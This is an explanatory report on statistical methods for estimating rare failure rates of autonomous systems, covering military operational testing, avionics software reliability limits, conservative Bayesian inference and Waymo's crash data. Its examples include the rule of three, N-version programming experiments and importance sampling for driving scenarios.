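# Estimating failure rates of autonomous systems that cannot be tested under real adversarial conditions

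## What a test can measure and why war cannot be rehearsed

Autonomous systems carry out tasks without a person directing each step. Examples include missile-defence batteries that pick their own targets, driverless cars, aircraft flight computers and AI agents that work through a job on someone's computer. Engineers can estimate how often such a system fails from its record in tests and in use so far. The estimate matters most for rare and severe failures, which seldom appear in either record. Weapons are harder still to assess because their worst failures would happen in a war, in a crisis or against an opponent working to defeat them, and these conditions mostly do not exist until the fighting starts.

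An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Suppose a commander receives one with a test report listing 300 trials and no failures. The commander wants to know how often the weapon will fail in war, but the trials are direct evidence only of how often it fails on the test range.

The Pentagon tests a weapon in two stages. In developmental testing, engineers check whether the system meets its design requirements. In operational testing, typical users operate it under conditions meant to resemble combat. The Defense Science Board's *Test and Evaluation* (2024), a study by an advisory committee to the US Secretary of Defense, pairs developmental testing with verification (does the system meet its specification?) and operational testing with validation (does it suit its intended use?). US law does not accept a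 computer simulation alone as an operational test, so the actual system must be tested in the field. The armed services run these tests, and an independent Pentagon office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees them. The National Research Council's *Operational Testing and System Acquisition* (1998) says that an operational test may be the first and only time anyone examines the complete system in a realistic setting before it enters service.

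### Failure rate, exposure and operational profile

A failure rate is the probability of failure per use, per hour or per mile, and it must be stated with its unit. A weapon that fails once in a thousand launches is very different from one that fails once in a thousand hours on watch. The expected number of failures is the rate multiplied by the exposure, which is the number of uses, hours, miles or aircraft on which the system could fail. For example, if a hypothetical air-defense battery attacks the wrong aircraft once in every 100,000 it detects, and it detects 2,000 a day, its crew should expect a wrong attack about every 50 days.

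The failure rate also depends on where and how people use the system. A system's operational profile is the mix of conditions it meets in use, with the share of uses in each. Its overall failure rate is the average of its failure rates in those conditions, weighted by their shares. For example, a radar might never fail in quiet conditions but fail one time in ten under heavy jamming. If 1% of its uses are under heavy jamming, its overall failure rate is 0.1% per use. If half are, the same radar has a failure rate of 5%.

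A defensive weapon can fail by missing an attack or by carrying out an unintended engagement, meaning a use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to attack. The two need separate counts because a miss can happen each time a missile comes in, while an unintended engagement can happen each time an airliner or friendly jet is in view. So 300 interception trials over an empty range provide no test of unintended engagements. If a friendly aircraft had been in view during 20 of those trials, only those 20 would count, and even if none led to an unintended engagement, the rate could still be as high as about 14% per friendly aircraft seen. A looser rule for firing also tends to let fewer attackers through but hit more bystanders.

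### The rule of three

The 14% comes from a short calculation that recurs throughout this subject. Let p be the failure rate per trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that one trial passes is 1 − p, and the chance that n trials all pass is (1 − p)^n. A large p makes a spotless record improbable. The upper bound is the value of p at which a spotless record would come up only 5% of the time:

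(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

According to the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n independent trials without failure is about 3/n. For 300 trials, this gives 1% per trial (the exact value is 0.99%). For 20 trials, it gives 15% (the exact value is 14%).

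The bound means that if the weapon's true failure rate were above 1%, fewer than one test campaign in twenty would finish without a failure, as this one did. The true rate may be a hundred times lower. Lowering the bound to one failure in a thousand takes 3,000 trials without a failure, and lowering it to one in a million takes three million, which is out of the question for anything that costs as much as a missile.

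One failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%, so it matters who decides what counts as a failure. The National Research Council described the "scoring conference" of the 1990s, in which six to eight people, including testers, evaluators and representatives of the programme manager, reviewed possible failures and decided which to count and which to leave out of the regular evaluation. The Council noted that some of them might have interests in the result that had little to do with the weapon's value.

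The rule also rests on three assumptions, and each can fail on its own.

One assumption is that the trials are independent. Common-cause failures, in which one fault or condition makes several units fail together, violate this assumption, and identical software in every unit is an obvious possible cause. Suppose the 300 trials were 30 outings of ten drones, and the ten drones in an outing always passed or failed together because they shared a program, a target and the day's weather. Then the commander effectively has 30 trials, and the bound on the failure rate is about 10%.

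The system must also stay the same. Schmidt, Guertin and Robert write in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that the US Navy updated the Aegis combat software on its warships at sea in 2024, and that each such change needs fresh verification, including a check that the fix broke nothing else. Strictly, an update resets the number of trials, n, to zero. Engineers will usually reply that most of the old record still applies, and they will often be right, but that is a judgment about the software that the rule of three cannot inform.

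Estimating a failure rate from trials assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the conditions of use, and that assumption fails in war. If jamming will affect a third of wartime uses, about a third of the trials should include jamming of the sort the enemy will actually use. Even moving from the developer's tests to a more realistic range tends to bring surprises. According to DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report*, conditions in operational tests "routinely reveal new vulnerabilities and failure modes". The step from the range to a war is much larger, so it will probably reveal others.

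### How war differs from the range

An adaptive adversary changes tactics or equipment in response to the system. Unlike bad weather, such an enemy looks for the conditions in which a weapon fails and creates them as often as possible, as Russian jammers did with satellite-guided shells in Ukraine. The conditions a weapon meets in war therefore depend on its own weak points. As Schmidt and colleagues write, "No test fully anticipates a wily opponent." DoD Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons, asks for weapons that work against adaptive adversaries, but on a test range the enemy is played by colleagues with the equipment they have.

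Opponents adapt at very different speeds. For devices that suppress roadside bombs, the Defense Science Board estimates that the time available to produce a new capability can shrink to days or hours. In electronic warfare, both sides' equipment may come to adapt faster than people can react, and the Board accepts that a learning system may meet situations its formal tests did not cover. Large programmes face a slower version of the problem, because the threat changes in the years between setting the requirements and running the operational test. The Board writes that predictions of the threat "will never be fully accurate". DOT&E judged the threat level in the F-15EX fighter's tests adequate for the aircraft's current missions, but the mission-level tests left out some advanced, longer-range enemy weapons that were becoming operational just as the fighter entered service.

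The enemy also hides what it has, so testers can stage only what intelligence services have found out and somebody has turned into a usable target or model. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), shows how little that can be. Recent shipboard electronic warfare programmes had only two threat models that the intelligence community had validated. The Navy still needs a moving target that accurately represents a diesel-electric submarine. More generally, rival powers are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon develops validated, detailed models. Even a careful operational test that completes its plan can cover only a fraction of what a ship might meet.

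Each side also hides its own methods. An air force that uses its best jamming mode over an open range gives foreign listeners a chance to record it. The Defense Science Board lists "unwillingness to expose system capabilities in live testing" among the reasons why physical tests cannot always reproduce the real operating environment. The F-15's new electronic-warfare suite, EPAWSS, is an example. According to DOT&E, the Air Force ran it in a laboratory against two simulators of enemy threats in July 2023, then flew it over ranges in Florida and Nevada from August 2023 to January 2024. The test director then declared it operationally effective. But Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *F-15 EW Suite Declared 'Effective,' But Full Extent of Capabilities in Combat Less Clear*, reported that nobody could evaluate the suite to its limits, partly because the ranges were inadequate and partly because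 the Air Force did not want to reveal the suite's capabilities in open air. Presumably, the modes pilots would most want in a war have had the least open-air testing.

Tests also cannot reproduce the scale of a war between large powers, which would put hundreds of aircraft, ships, missiles and jammers into the same space, where they would affect one another in ways that no test of a single weapon would reveal. The Defense Science Board calls it "virtually impossible" to assess capabilities accurately across a whole theatre of war from a few live aircraft. DOT&E adds that both enemy and American weapons now reach far beyond the airspace of the open-air ranges, where safety, security, cost and logistics already limit testing.

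The main remedy is simulation, and the most advanced example is the Joint Simulation Environment, in which pilots fly simulated F-35s against dense enemy defences. Pilots can try things there that would be too dangerous, expensive or revealing in open-air tests, and the Air Force's test centre has formally accepted it for operational testing of the F-35. Its builders checked it by flying missions with real F-35s, flying the same missions in the simulator, and comparing the results, so the check covers only the conditions of the real flights. In the more crowded fights for which the simulator exists, its accuracy depends on whether the physics and the models of enemy equipment still hold. DOT&E wants more aircraft, emitters and weapon types added so that it can represent the first night of a war with a peer. Simulation is also not always cheaper than physical testing. For the shock trials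 of the aircraft carrier *Gerald Ford*, the projected cost of a simulation-based assessment was about three times that of the physical test.

Crews in a test also differ from crews in war. The law calls for "typical military users" in an operational test, which addresses their skill but not their state of mind. Safety rules keep them from the danger that would frighten them, and a test is usually too short to exhaust them as weeks of alerts would. Schmidt and colleagues say new test methods are still needed to determine whether teams of people and AI "perform reliably under fire." The Defense Science Board describes two failures of trust, in which people hand control to a system they doubt because they have no other option, or refuse to rely on one they believe to be sound. Frightened or exhausted crews could plausibly do either more often, which would change the operational profile by changing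 when and how the weapon operates. The Board expects training to solve this, but its own examples give some reason for doubt. In one, DOT&E found that training had not prepared soldiers to troubleshoot an Army command-post system, even though they were not under fire.

Real crises are too few to provide a good estimate of the failure rate. A battery may fire many times in one war, but those firings share an enemy, a landscape and a set of orders, so for predicting the next war they are closer to one trial than to many. If a system has come through three crises without a failure, and each counts as one trial, the exact equation gives an upper bound of 63% on its failure rate per crisis. Ten crises without a failure, more than most weapons will ever see, lower the bound only to 26%. In *Operational Test & Evaluation Considerations for Emerging Technologies*, written while he was in office,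 Schmidt set the goal to "eliminate failure on first use in combat". The goal is sensible but hard to verify, because the first use in combat is also the first observation under real combat conditions.

### What an untested share does to the bound

A small calculation shows how much this costs. The numbers are illustrative and describe no real weapon. Return to the commander's 300 clean trials, which give a bound of 1% per use in the conditions that the testers covered. Now suppose that 5% of wartime uses will fall in conditions that they did not cover, and that, for all anyone knows, the system fails every time there. The overall bound is the weighted average:

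0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.95%

or about 6% per use. Most of it comes from the part of the profile with no data. If the testers run another 10,000 trials of the same kind without a failure, the bound for the tested conditions falls to about 0.03%, and the overall bound falls to 5.03%. No number of further trials of that kind can take it below 5%.

| Clean trials | Bound if 0% of uses are untested | Bound if 5% are untested | Bound if 20% are untested |
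|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 6.0% | 20.8% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 20.1% |
| 10,300 | 0.03% | 5.03% | 20.02% |

The worst case assumes that a weapon fails every time in untested conditions, which is too harsh for most weapons. If engineers can defend a ceiling of 20% for the failure rate in those conditions, the overall bound after 300 trials drops to about 2%. But the 20% comes from their judgment about the design, not from the trials, so the bound is only as good as that judgment.

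Sixty clean trials in the missing conditions would lower the overall bound more than the 10,000 trials would. They would reduce the bound on the failure rate in those conditions to about 5%, and the overall bound to about 1.2%, though with confidence nearer 90% than 95% because two separate bounds must hold at once. But running these trials requires knowing which conditions are missing and being able to stage them, which secrecy and scale prevent. The assumption that the missing conditions occur in 5% of engagements was also a guess about the enemy's behaviour. If the enemy finds the weak condition and creates it in half of all engagements, the same 300 clean trials support a bound of about 50% per use.

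## Flight-control software and the limit of one failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation sets a reliability target far beyond anything the commander's 300 trials could support. A failure that could bring down an airliner should occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or 10^-9 per hour. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, all the systems of an aircraft together should cause less than one accident in ten million hours, or 10^-7 per hour. Dividing that allowance equally among 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, a round number assumed for a typical large aircraft, gives 10^-9 per hour for each.

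The target is strict because a fleet flies so many hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) repeat a calculation that, at 10^-9 failures per hour, a critical system has about one chance in ten of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. This implies about 100 million flight hours, so a rate of 10^-7 per hour would lead to about ten such failures from that system alone. Military requirements are often looser. Littlewood and Strigini explain that protection from an enemy tends to need sophisticated technology, which conflicts with the simple, conservative designs needed to protect against a system's own faults.

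The aviation authorities in effect dropped the numerical limit for software. Littlewood and Strigini quote the American requirement with its proviso, "excluding software faults". DO-178, the industry's guide to certifying airborne software, examined methods for estimating how many errors remain after verification and concluded that none deserved the confidence required. It therefore prescribes good development practice and documentation, and sets no failure rate.

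Software does not wear out as hardware does when metal fatigues or connectors corrode. A fault in a program is a design mistake that is there from the start and stays until somebody removes it. Butler and Finelli (1993) point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program is, in this sense, simply correct or incorrect. A failure rate is still meaningful, because nobody knows when the input that triggers a fault will next arrive. Littlewood (2000) stresses in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that this rate applies to the program in a particular environment. A spare computer running the same program protects against a broken chip but not against a design fault, since both machines contain the mistake.

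### How long the test would take

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, treated the program as a black box that receives inputs and returns right or wrong answers. If it fails with probability p on each input and receives K inputs an hour, its chance of failing at least once in t hours is

1 − (1 − p)^(Kt)

They took as their example a failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour flight. That is 10^-10 per hour, ten times stricter than the aviation figure. For a program that handles ten inputs a second, p must be about 2.8 × 10^-15. The mean time to failure is then about 10^10 hours. Testers who run several copies at once and stop at the first failure can expect to wait this long:

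| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli add that budgets rarely allow testing more than ten copies, and that a test which ends at the first failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. By the rule of three, demonstrating the aviation target of 10^-9 failures per hour requires about 3 billion failure-free hours. That is about 340,000 years on one unit, or thirty times the combined flying life of the 1,000 aircraft above.

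Running the tests faster than real time helps only when a program receives inputs rarely. If a program receives one input a day and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected wait falls to 1.3 years, and at one input a month it falls to 16 days. A flight-control program receives ten or more inputs a second and usually needs most of its computer's capacity, so running its tests faster saves little time. A person or program must also check each answer, which often takes longer than producing it.

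### Extrapolating from the bugs already fixed

A reliability growth model fits a curve to the failure rates of successive versions of a program as bugs are fixed. It then extends the curve to estimate the failure rate of the latest version, which has had little testing of its own. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was removed and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that improvement continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. The 23rd would appear about once in 10^14 inputs, so finding it would take about 340,000 years. Across the experiment's six programs, the estimated time to find the last bug that had to be removed ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

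Progress slows because the most frequent faults show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini tracked the testing of a command and control system. By the 40th failure, total running time was 22 times the mean time to failure estimated at that point, and by the 130th it was 70 times the estimate at that point. Littlewood also cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each appear only once in 5,000 years of running.

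Repairs can also introduce new faults, though most growth models assume that they do not. For safety-critical software, Littlewood conservatively advises treating the repaired program as a new one and counting only the failure-free running time since the last fix. This resets n to zero, as a software update to a weapon does.

### Several versions and a vote

Engineers protect aircraft against hardware failures by installing several units and taking a majority vote of their outputs. N-version programming applies the same idea to software design faults. Separate teams write N programs from one specification, the programs run side by side, and the majority answer is used. Suppose three versions each fail on one input in a million. If they fail independently, the probability that two or more fail on the same input is about 3 × 10^-12. At one input a second, Butler and Finelli calculate a failure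 probability of about 10^-8 for an hour's flight, which no feasible test could establish directly. But this gain depends on independence. If the failures are not independent, the probability of failure in that hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption directly in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system to read radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared their answers with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

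Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the cases. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 cases, a figure derived from the test statistic Knight and Leveson give. They counted 1,255, about ten times as many. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared mistakes were ordinary. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot one of the two arrangements in which they do.

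Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. Their programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. Still, the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with the others. Littlewood gives a reason to expect shared failures elsewhere. Some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure on an input suggests that the input is difficult and that other versions are more likely to fail on it too. He accepts that a vote among versions generally beats a single version, but engineers have no way to know by how much in a particular case.

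Testing cannot easily supply that knowledge. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours, so that independent versions would almost never fail together. Suppose two actually fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and the engineers might conclude that the versions were independent and underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of several hundred. An experiment like Knight and Leveson's can disprove independence for moderately reliable programs, but no feasible experiment can prove it for programs that almost never fail. Language models have since made extra versions cheap to produce, and people have begun to experiment with them again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), but testing them for independence would take just as long.

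### Even odds

Littlewood and Strigini asked what a clean record implies about the next stretch of use. Suppose that failures arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour. If λ were known, the chance of t hours without a failure would be e^(−λt). To represent near-ignorance, Littlewood and Strigini used a flat prior, meaning that before the test every value of λ counts as equally plausible. After t clean hours, Bayes' theorem weights each value by the chance it gave to that clean record. Scaled so that the total probability is 1, the weights are

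t × e^(−λt)

The chance of surviving s more hours is e^(−λs), averaged over those weights:

∫ e^(−λs) × t e^(−λt) dλ = t ∫ e^(−λ(t + s)) dλ = t/(t + s)

where both integrals run from zero to infinity. If s equals t, the answer is one half. A program with 1,000 clean hours thus has a 99% chance of surviving a ten-hour flight, even odds of surviving another 1,000 hours, and about a 0.1% chance of surviving a million. Even odds of surviving a billion hours require a billion clean hours first.

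The flat prior gives absurdly high failure rates the same weight as low ones, and Littlewood and Strigini call it "rather unrealistic". It agrees with the rule of three, since it gives a probability of e^(−3), or 5%, that λ exceeds 3/t. They also tried priors that express real confidence in the software. Suppose the requirement is even odds of surviving a million hours, and the software has run for 1,000 hours in testing without failing. In one of their examples, an assessor had to start at 45.8% to end at even odds, so the test added about four percentage points.

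A developer's track record gives only weak support for such a belief. If a method has produced n ultra-reliable products in n attempts, and the assessor started from ignorance, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes in eight attempts, the new product still has a one-in-ten chance of missing the target. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no measure of similarity between programs that would support this assumption.

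### Where a number is within reach

Even so, Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that leaving software out of the calculations does harm. In his example, a software component and a mechanical part back each other up, and the mechanical part fails with probability 10^-2. A third part can cause a failure by itself, with probability 10^-5. Engineers who follow the common practice of giving software an implausibly low failure rate, such as 10^-31, will spend their money on the third part. If the evidence supports only 10^-2 for the software, the pair fails together with probability 10^-4, assuming independence, which makes it ten times as likely as the third part to cause a failure. Even an estimate accurate to within a factor of ten would direct the engineers to the pair.

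Ashmore then shows that such estimates are feasible for some programs. About 4.61 million successful tests support a failure rate of 10^-6 per use with 99% confidence, and his automated set-up ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. Some programs are small enough to test on every possible input. A function that takes three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no flags has about 134 million, which a 32-core machine could work through in less than a day. He concedes that the approach does not suit every program. For software that runs continuously, the 4.61 million tests become 4.61 million hours of testing, which he says is "stretching the bounds of plausibility".

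The builders of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station originally wanted its reactor protection software, which acts only on demand, to meet a modest target of 10^-4 failures per demand. According to Littlewood, the tests were intensive but did not represent real operating demands, and the experts agreed that the evidence supported only 10^-3. A reassessment of the whole plant's safety found that 10^-3 was sufficient. A later campaign ran the kind of representative test that supports 10^-4 with 99% confidence, which takes about 46,000 failure-free demands.

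Sizewell B also has a much simpler, hard-wired backup system. Littlewood suggests that engineers might be able to show, with 99% confidence, that such a backup contains no design faults. Suppose the main software fails once in 10,000 demands, and its failures are independent of whether the backup has design faults. The two together would then fail at most once in a million demands, and engineers would not have to test for that rate directly.

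### Conservative Bayesian inference

Littlewood and Strigini showed how much the answer depends on the prior, but nobody can justify a complete prior. An assessor may have grounds to say "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand", but not to specify the whole distribution. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that with few or no failures in the record, the invented parts of the distribution can strongly influence the conclusion. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor instead states only what the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with that statement, and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives.

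Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, prove several theorems of this kind. Let a be the assessor's prior confidence that the failure rate per trial is at most ε, and let b be the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. After n independent trials without failure, their first theorem puts the confidence that the rate is at most b at no less than

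a(1 − ε)^n / [a(1 − ε)^n + (1 − a)(1 − b)^n]

The formula describes the most sceptical assessor whose beliefs fit the stated prior. This assessor believes that a good system has a failure rate of exactly ε, the worst that still counts as good, and that a bad one has a rate just above b, which makes it as hard as possible to tell from a good one. Each trial without a failure then shifts the odds slightly towards the good system.

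Salako and Muhammad's illustration is a safety monitor in a driverless car, with a prior confidence of 90% that its failure rate is at most 1.09 × 10^-10 per decision. Treating each flight hour as a trial and setting b at 10^-9 applies the theorem to the aviation target. For 95% confidence, the assessor needs:

| Prior confidence in 1.09 × 10^-10 per hour | Clean hours needed | Years on one unit |
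|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 billion | 377,000 |
| 80% | 1.7 billion | 200,000 |
| 90% | 840 million | 96,000 |
| 94% | 220 million | 25,000 |
| 95% | none | none |

A 90% prior cuts the rule of three's 3 billion hours by more than two thirds, but the remaining hours are still too many to test. Even a million failure-free hours would raise the confidence only from 90% to 90.008%. The method is more useful for less demanding claims. If an assessor is 80% confident that a weapon's failure rate is at most one in 10,000 uses, then reaching 95% confidence that the rate is at most one in 1,000 takes about 1,730 failure-free trials, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three.

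Salako and Muhammad's monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. If the assessor knows which type of failure occurred but has assumed a minimum only for the combined failure rate, a single failure reduces the conservative confidence to zero. No amount of failure-free operation then restores it, because a sceptic can argue that a good monitor almost never fails in that way. Confidence can recover if evidence supports a separate minimum rate for each type of failure. Salako and Muhammad also find that logs which count failures without recording their type can make an assessor dangerously optimistic. Misses and unintended engagements should therefore be recorded and counted separately.

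### When the future profile is unknown

All these calculations, like the rule of three, need trials that are a fair sample of future use. Salako and Muhammad define their trials narrowly, for example as daytime driving on dry city streets within a particular speed range with one version of the software. Littlewood and Strigini write that nobody can yet use tests in one environment to predict a program's reliability in another, because nobody knows how to measure the stress an environment puts on software.

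Suppose that 1% of future flight hours fall in conditions missing from the record. To keep their contribution to the overall failure rate below 10^-9 per hour, the failure rate in those conditions must stay below 10^-7 per hour. By the rule of three, showing this takes 30 million failure-free hours in conditions that nobody has yet met. Conservative Bayesian inference does not reduce that number, because failure-free hours elsewhere do not change the assessor's confidence about these conditions unless the assessor assumes a connection.

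Ashmore proposes running the tests under several plausible mixes of inputs and expects this to remain practical. This works if one of the mixes resembles the inputs the system will receive. But a fault that affects one input in a billion has a 99.5% chance of going undetected in 4.61 million random tests, and an adaptive adversary who discovers that input can use it every time.

Testing every possible input avoids this problem, because a program that handles them all correctly does so under any operational profile. Proving that a simple backup has no design faults also avoids it. Both methods still depend on a correct specification, and complete testing also requires a program with few possible inputs. Software that interprets camera images or radar returns has far too many. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) also rules out assuming that driverless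 cars are free of faults, because they rely on imperfect machine learning to perform a complex task.

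## Driverless cars and the miles needed to measure rare crashes

Failure rates are nonetheless easier to measure for driverless cars than for systems that cannot be tested in the conditions they will face, because companies can run large fleets in ordinary traffic and count the crashes. Those traffic conditions are largely the same as in later use, and human drivers on the same streets provide a crash rate for comparison.

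Even so, people crash fatally so seldom that the comparison takes hundreds of millions of miles. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher. By the rule of three, the distance is 3 divided by 1.09 × 10^-8, or about 275 million miles. Google's 55 test cars had by then driven about 1.3 million miles by themselves. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million.

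A large enough fleet will have some deaths, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how far it must drive to measure its rate. After x deaths, the 95% interval reaches about 1.96/√x on either side of the estimate, as a fraction of it. Getting that down to 20% takes 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a car is 20% safer than people takes 11 billion miles, if the test is to have an 80% chance of succeeding. Less severe outcomes need far fewer miles:

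| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than people's, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than people's | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

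Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before release, and recommended simulation and pilot studies alongside it. In a mailing-list discussion quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), Lorenzo Strigini agreed that this holds for anyone whose only evidence is accident-free miles. Conservative Bayesian inference can reduce the number of miles needed if the assessor has other grounds for confidence.

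The 11 billion miles also depend on the assumption that the car is 20% safer than human drivers. A much safer car would need far fewer miles. Two or fewer deaths in 580 million miles would show, with 95% confidence, that a car's fatality rate is below the human rate. A car whose true rate was 80% below the human rate would have about an 87% chance of passing that test.

### What the fleets have shown so far

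Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo says it now adds more than 4 million miles a week. The company compares its crashes with those in police records from the counties where it operates, leaving out motorways. It weights the human crash rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes.

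The counts and intervals below follow from Waymo's published differences, using the exact Poisson method and treating the human rate as known.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

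The last row is based on three crashes. Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and lists a case as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Two more crashes in that row would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%. The figures for single cities are even less certain. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes over 8.6 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about two over that distance, and a fleet exactly as safe as those drivers would have about a 15% chance of having none.

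*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), the peer-reviewed study behind the method, covers fewer miles, 56.7 million, and splits the crashes into 11 types. Waymo's cars did not do significantly worse than people in any of them. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reported the study's headline figure, 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, without a confidence interval. At the human rate that Waymo now uses, people would have had about 12 serious crashes over that distance, so the 85% must be based on about two crashes by Waymo's cars, and the interval would run from roughly 40% to 98%. Waymo's mileage has since increased fivefold, which has narrowed the interval considerably.

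Nobody can yet make the same comparison for deaths. Waymo writes that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result, so it reports fatal crashes only within broader categories, such as "serious injury or worse". Its mileage has almost reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure assumes no deaths. A single death in 271 million miles would put the upper bound on its death rate at about 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the 1.09 for human drivers. The 1.09 is also a poor match, since it covers every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles. If Waymo keeps driving 4 million miles a week, it will reach 580 million miles around the end of 2027.

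The human benchmark for non-fatal crashes has weaknesses too. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that the US road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates go unreported, because people often don't report minor ones. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it suits estimates of what happens when Waymo replaces the average driver but is of little use for comparing its cars with a sober, attentive one. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, because the public mileage data come as annual averages. Neither the Waymo data nor the human data include much driving in snow.

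Most of Waymo's research also pools miles from every software release. Waymo argues that splitting the miles would widen the intervals, and that researchers also pooled versions when they studied automatic emergency braking. But this makes the crash rate over the 271 million miles an average across many versions, most of which are no longer in use. As with the Aegis updates, using the old miles as evidence for the current release requires a judgment about the software.

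Waymo's staff produced most of this evidence, but they used crash reports that every operator must file with NHTSA, and Waymo publishes the data for others to check. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses the reports from all operators of automated driving systems. It has no mileage data, so it can calculate only the mix of crash types, not crash rates. That mix is consistent with Waymo's finding that intersection crashes have fallen most. In Waymo's latest figures, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are down 96%, while rear-end injury crashes are down only 48% and make up nearly half of those that remain.

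### Making rare crashes frequent

Developers need some estimate before releasing each new version, but fleet data arrive only after the cars are on the road. Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. But the simulations covered only crashes that people had, and the software might cause others that people would avoid.

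To estimate a failure rate, testers need random scenarios. A scenario here is a short stretch of traffic, such as a car ahead braking or a cyclist crossing. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, write the failure rate per scenario as the average of f(x) over scenarios drawn according to p(x), where f(x) is 1 if scenario x ends in a crash and 0 if it does not, and p(x) is the probability of meeting x on the road.

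Plain sampling draws scenarios as often as they occur in real driving and counts the crashes. If the true rate is one crash per million scenarios, a million runs will produce one crash on average, and more than a third of the time they will produce none. Estimating the rate to within about 10% takes about 100 million runs. Rare-event simulation instead makes crashes more frequent, then corrects the estimate for the increase.

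In importance sampling, the tester draws scenarios from a different distribution, q(x), that contains more of the dangerous ones. Each crash then counts not as 1 but as the weight

w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

and the estimate is the sum of the weights divided by the number of runs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the car ahead brakes very hard in one scenario out of 10,000, and that the driverless car hits it in 1% of those cases and never crashes otherwise. The true rate is then one in a million. The tester makes hard braking happen in half of 10,000 runs. About 50 of those 5,000 runs end in a crash, and each one counts as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The sum is 0.01, and dividing by 10,000 runs gives one in a million. Plain sampling would need 50 million runs to collect 50 crashes.

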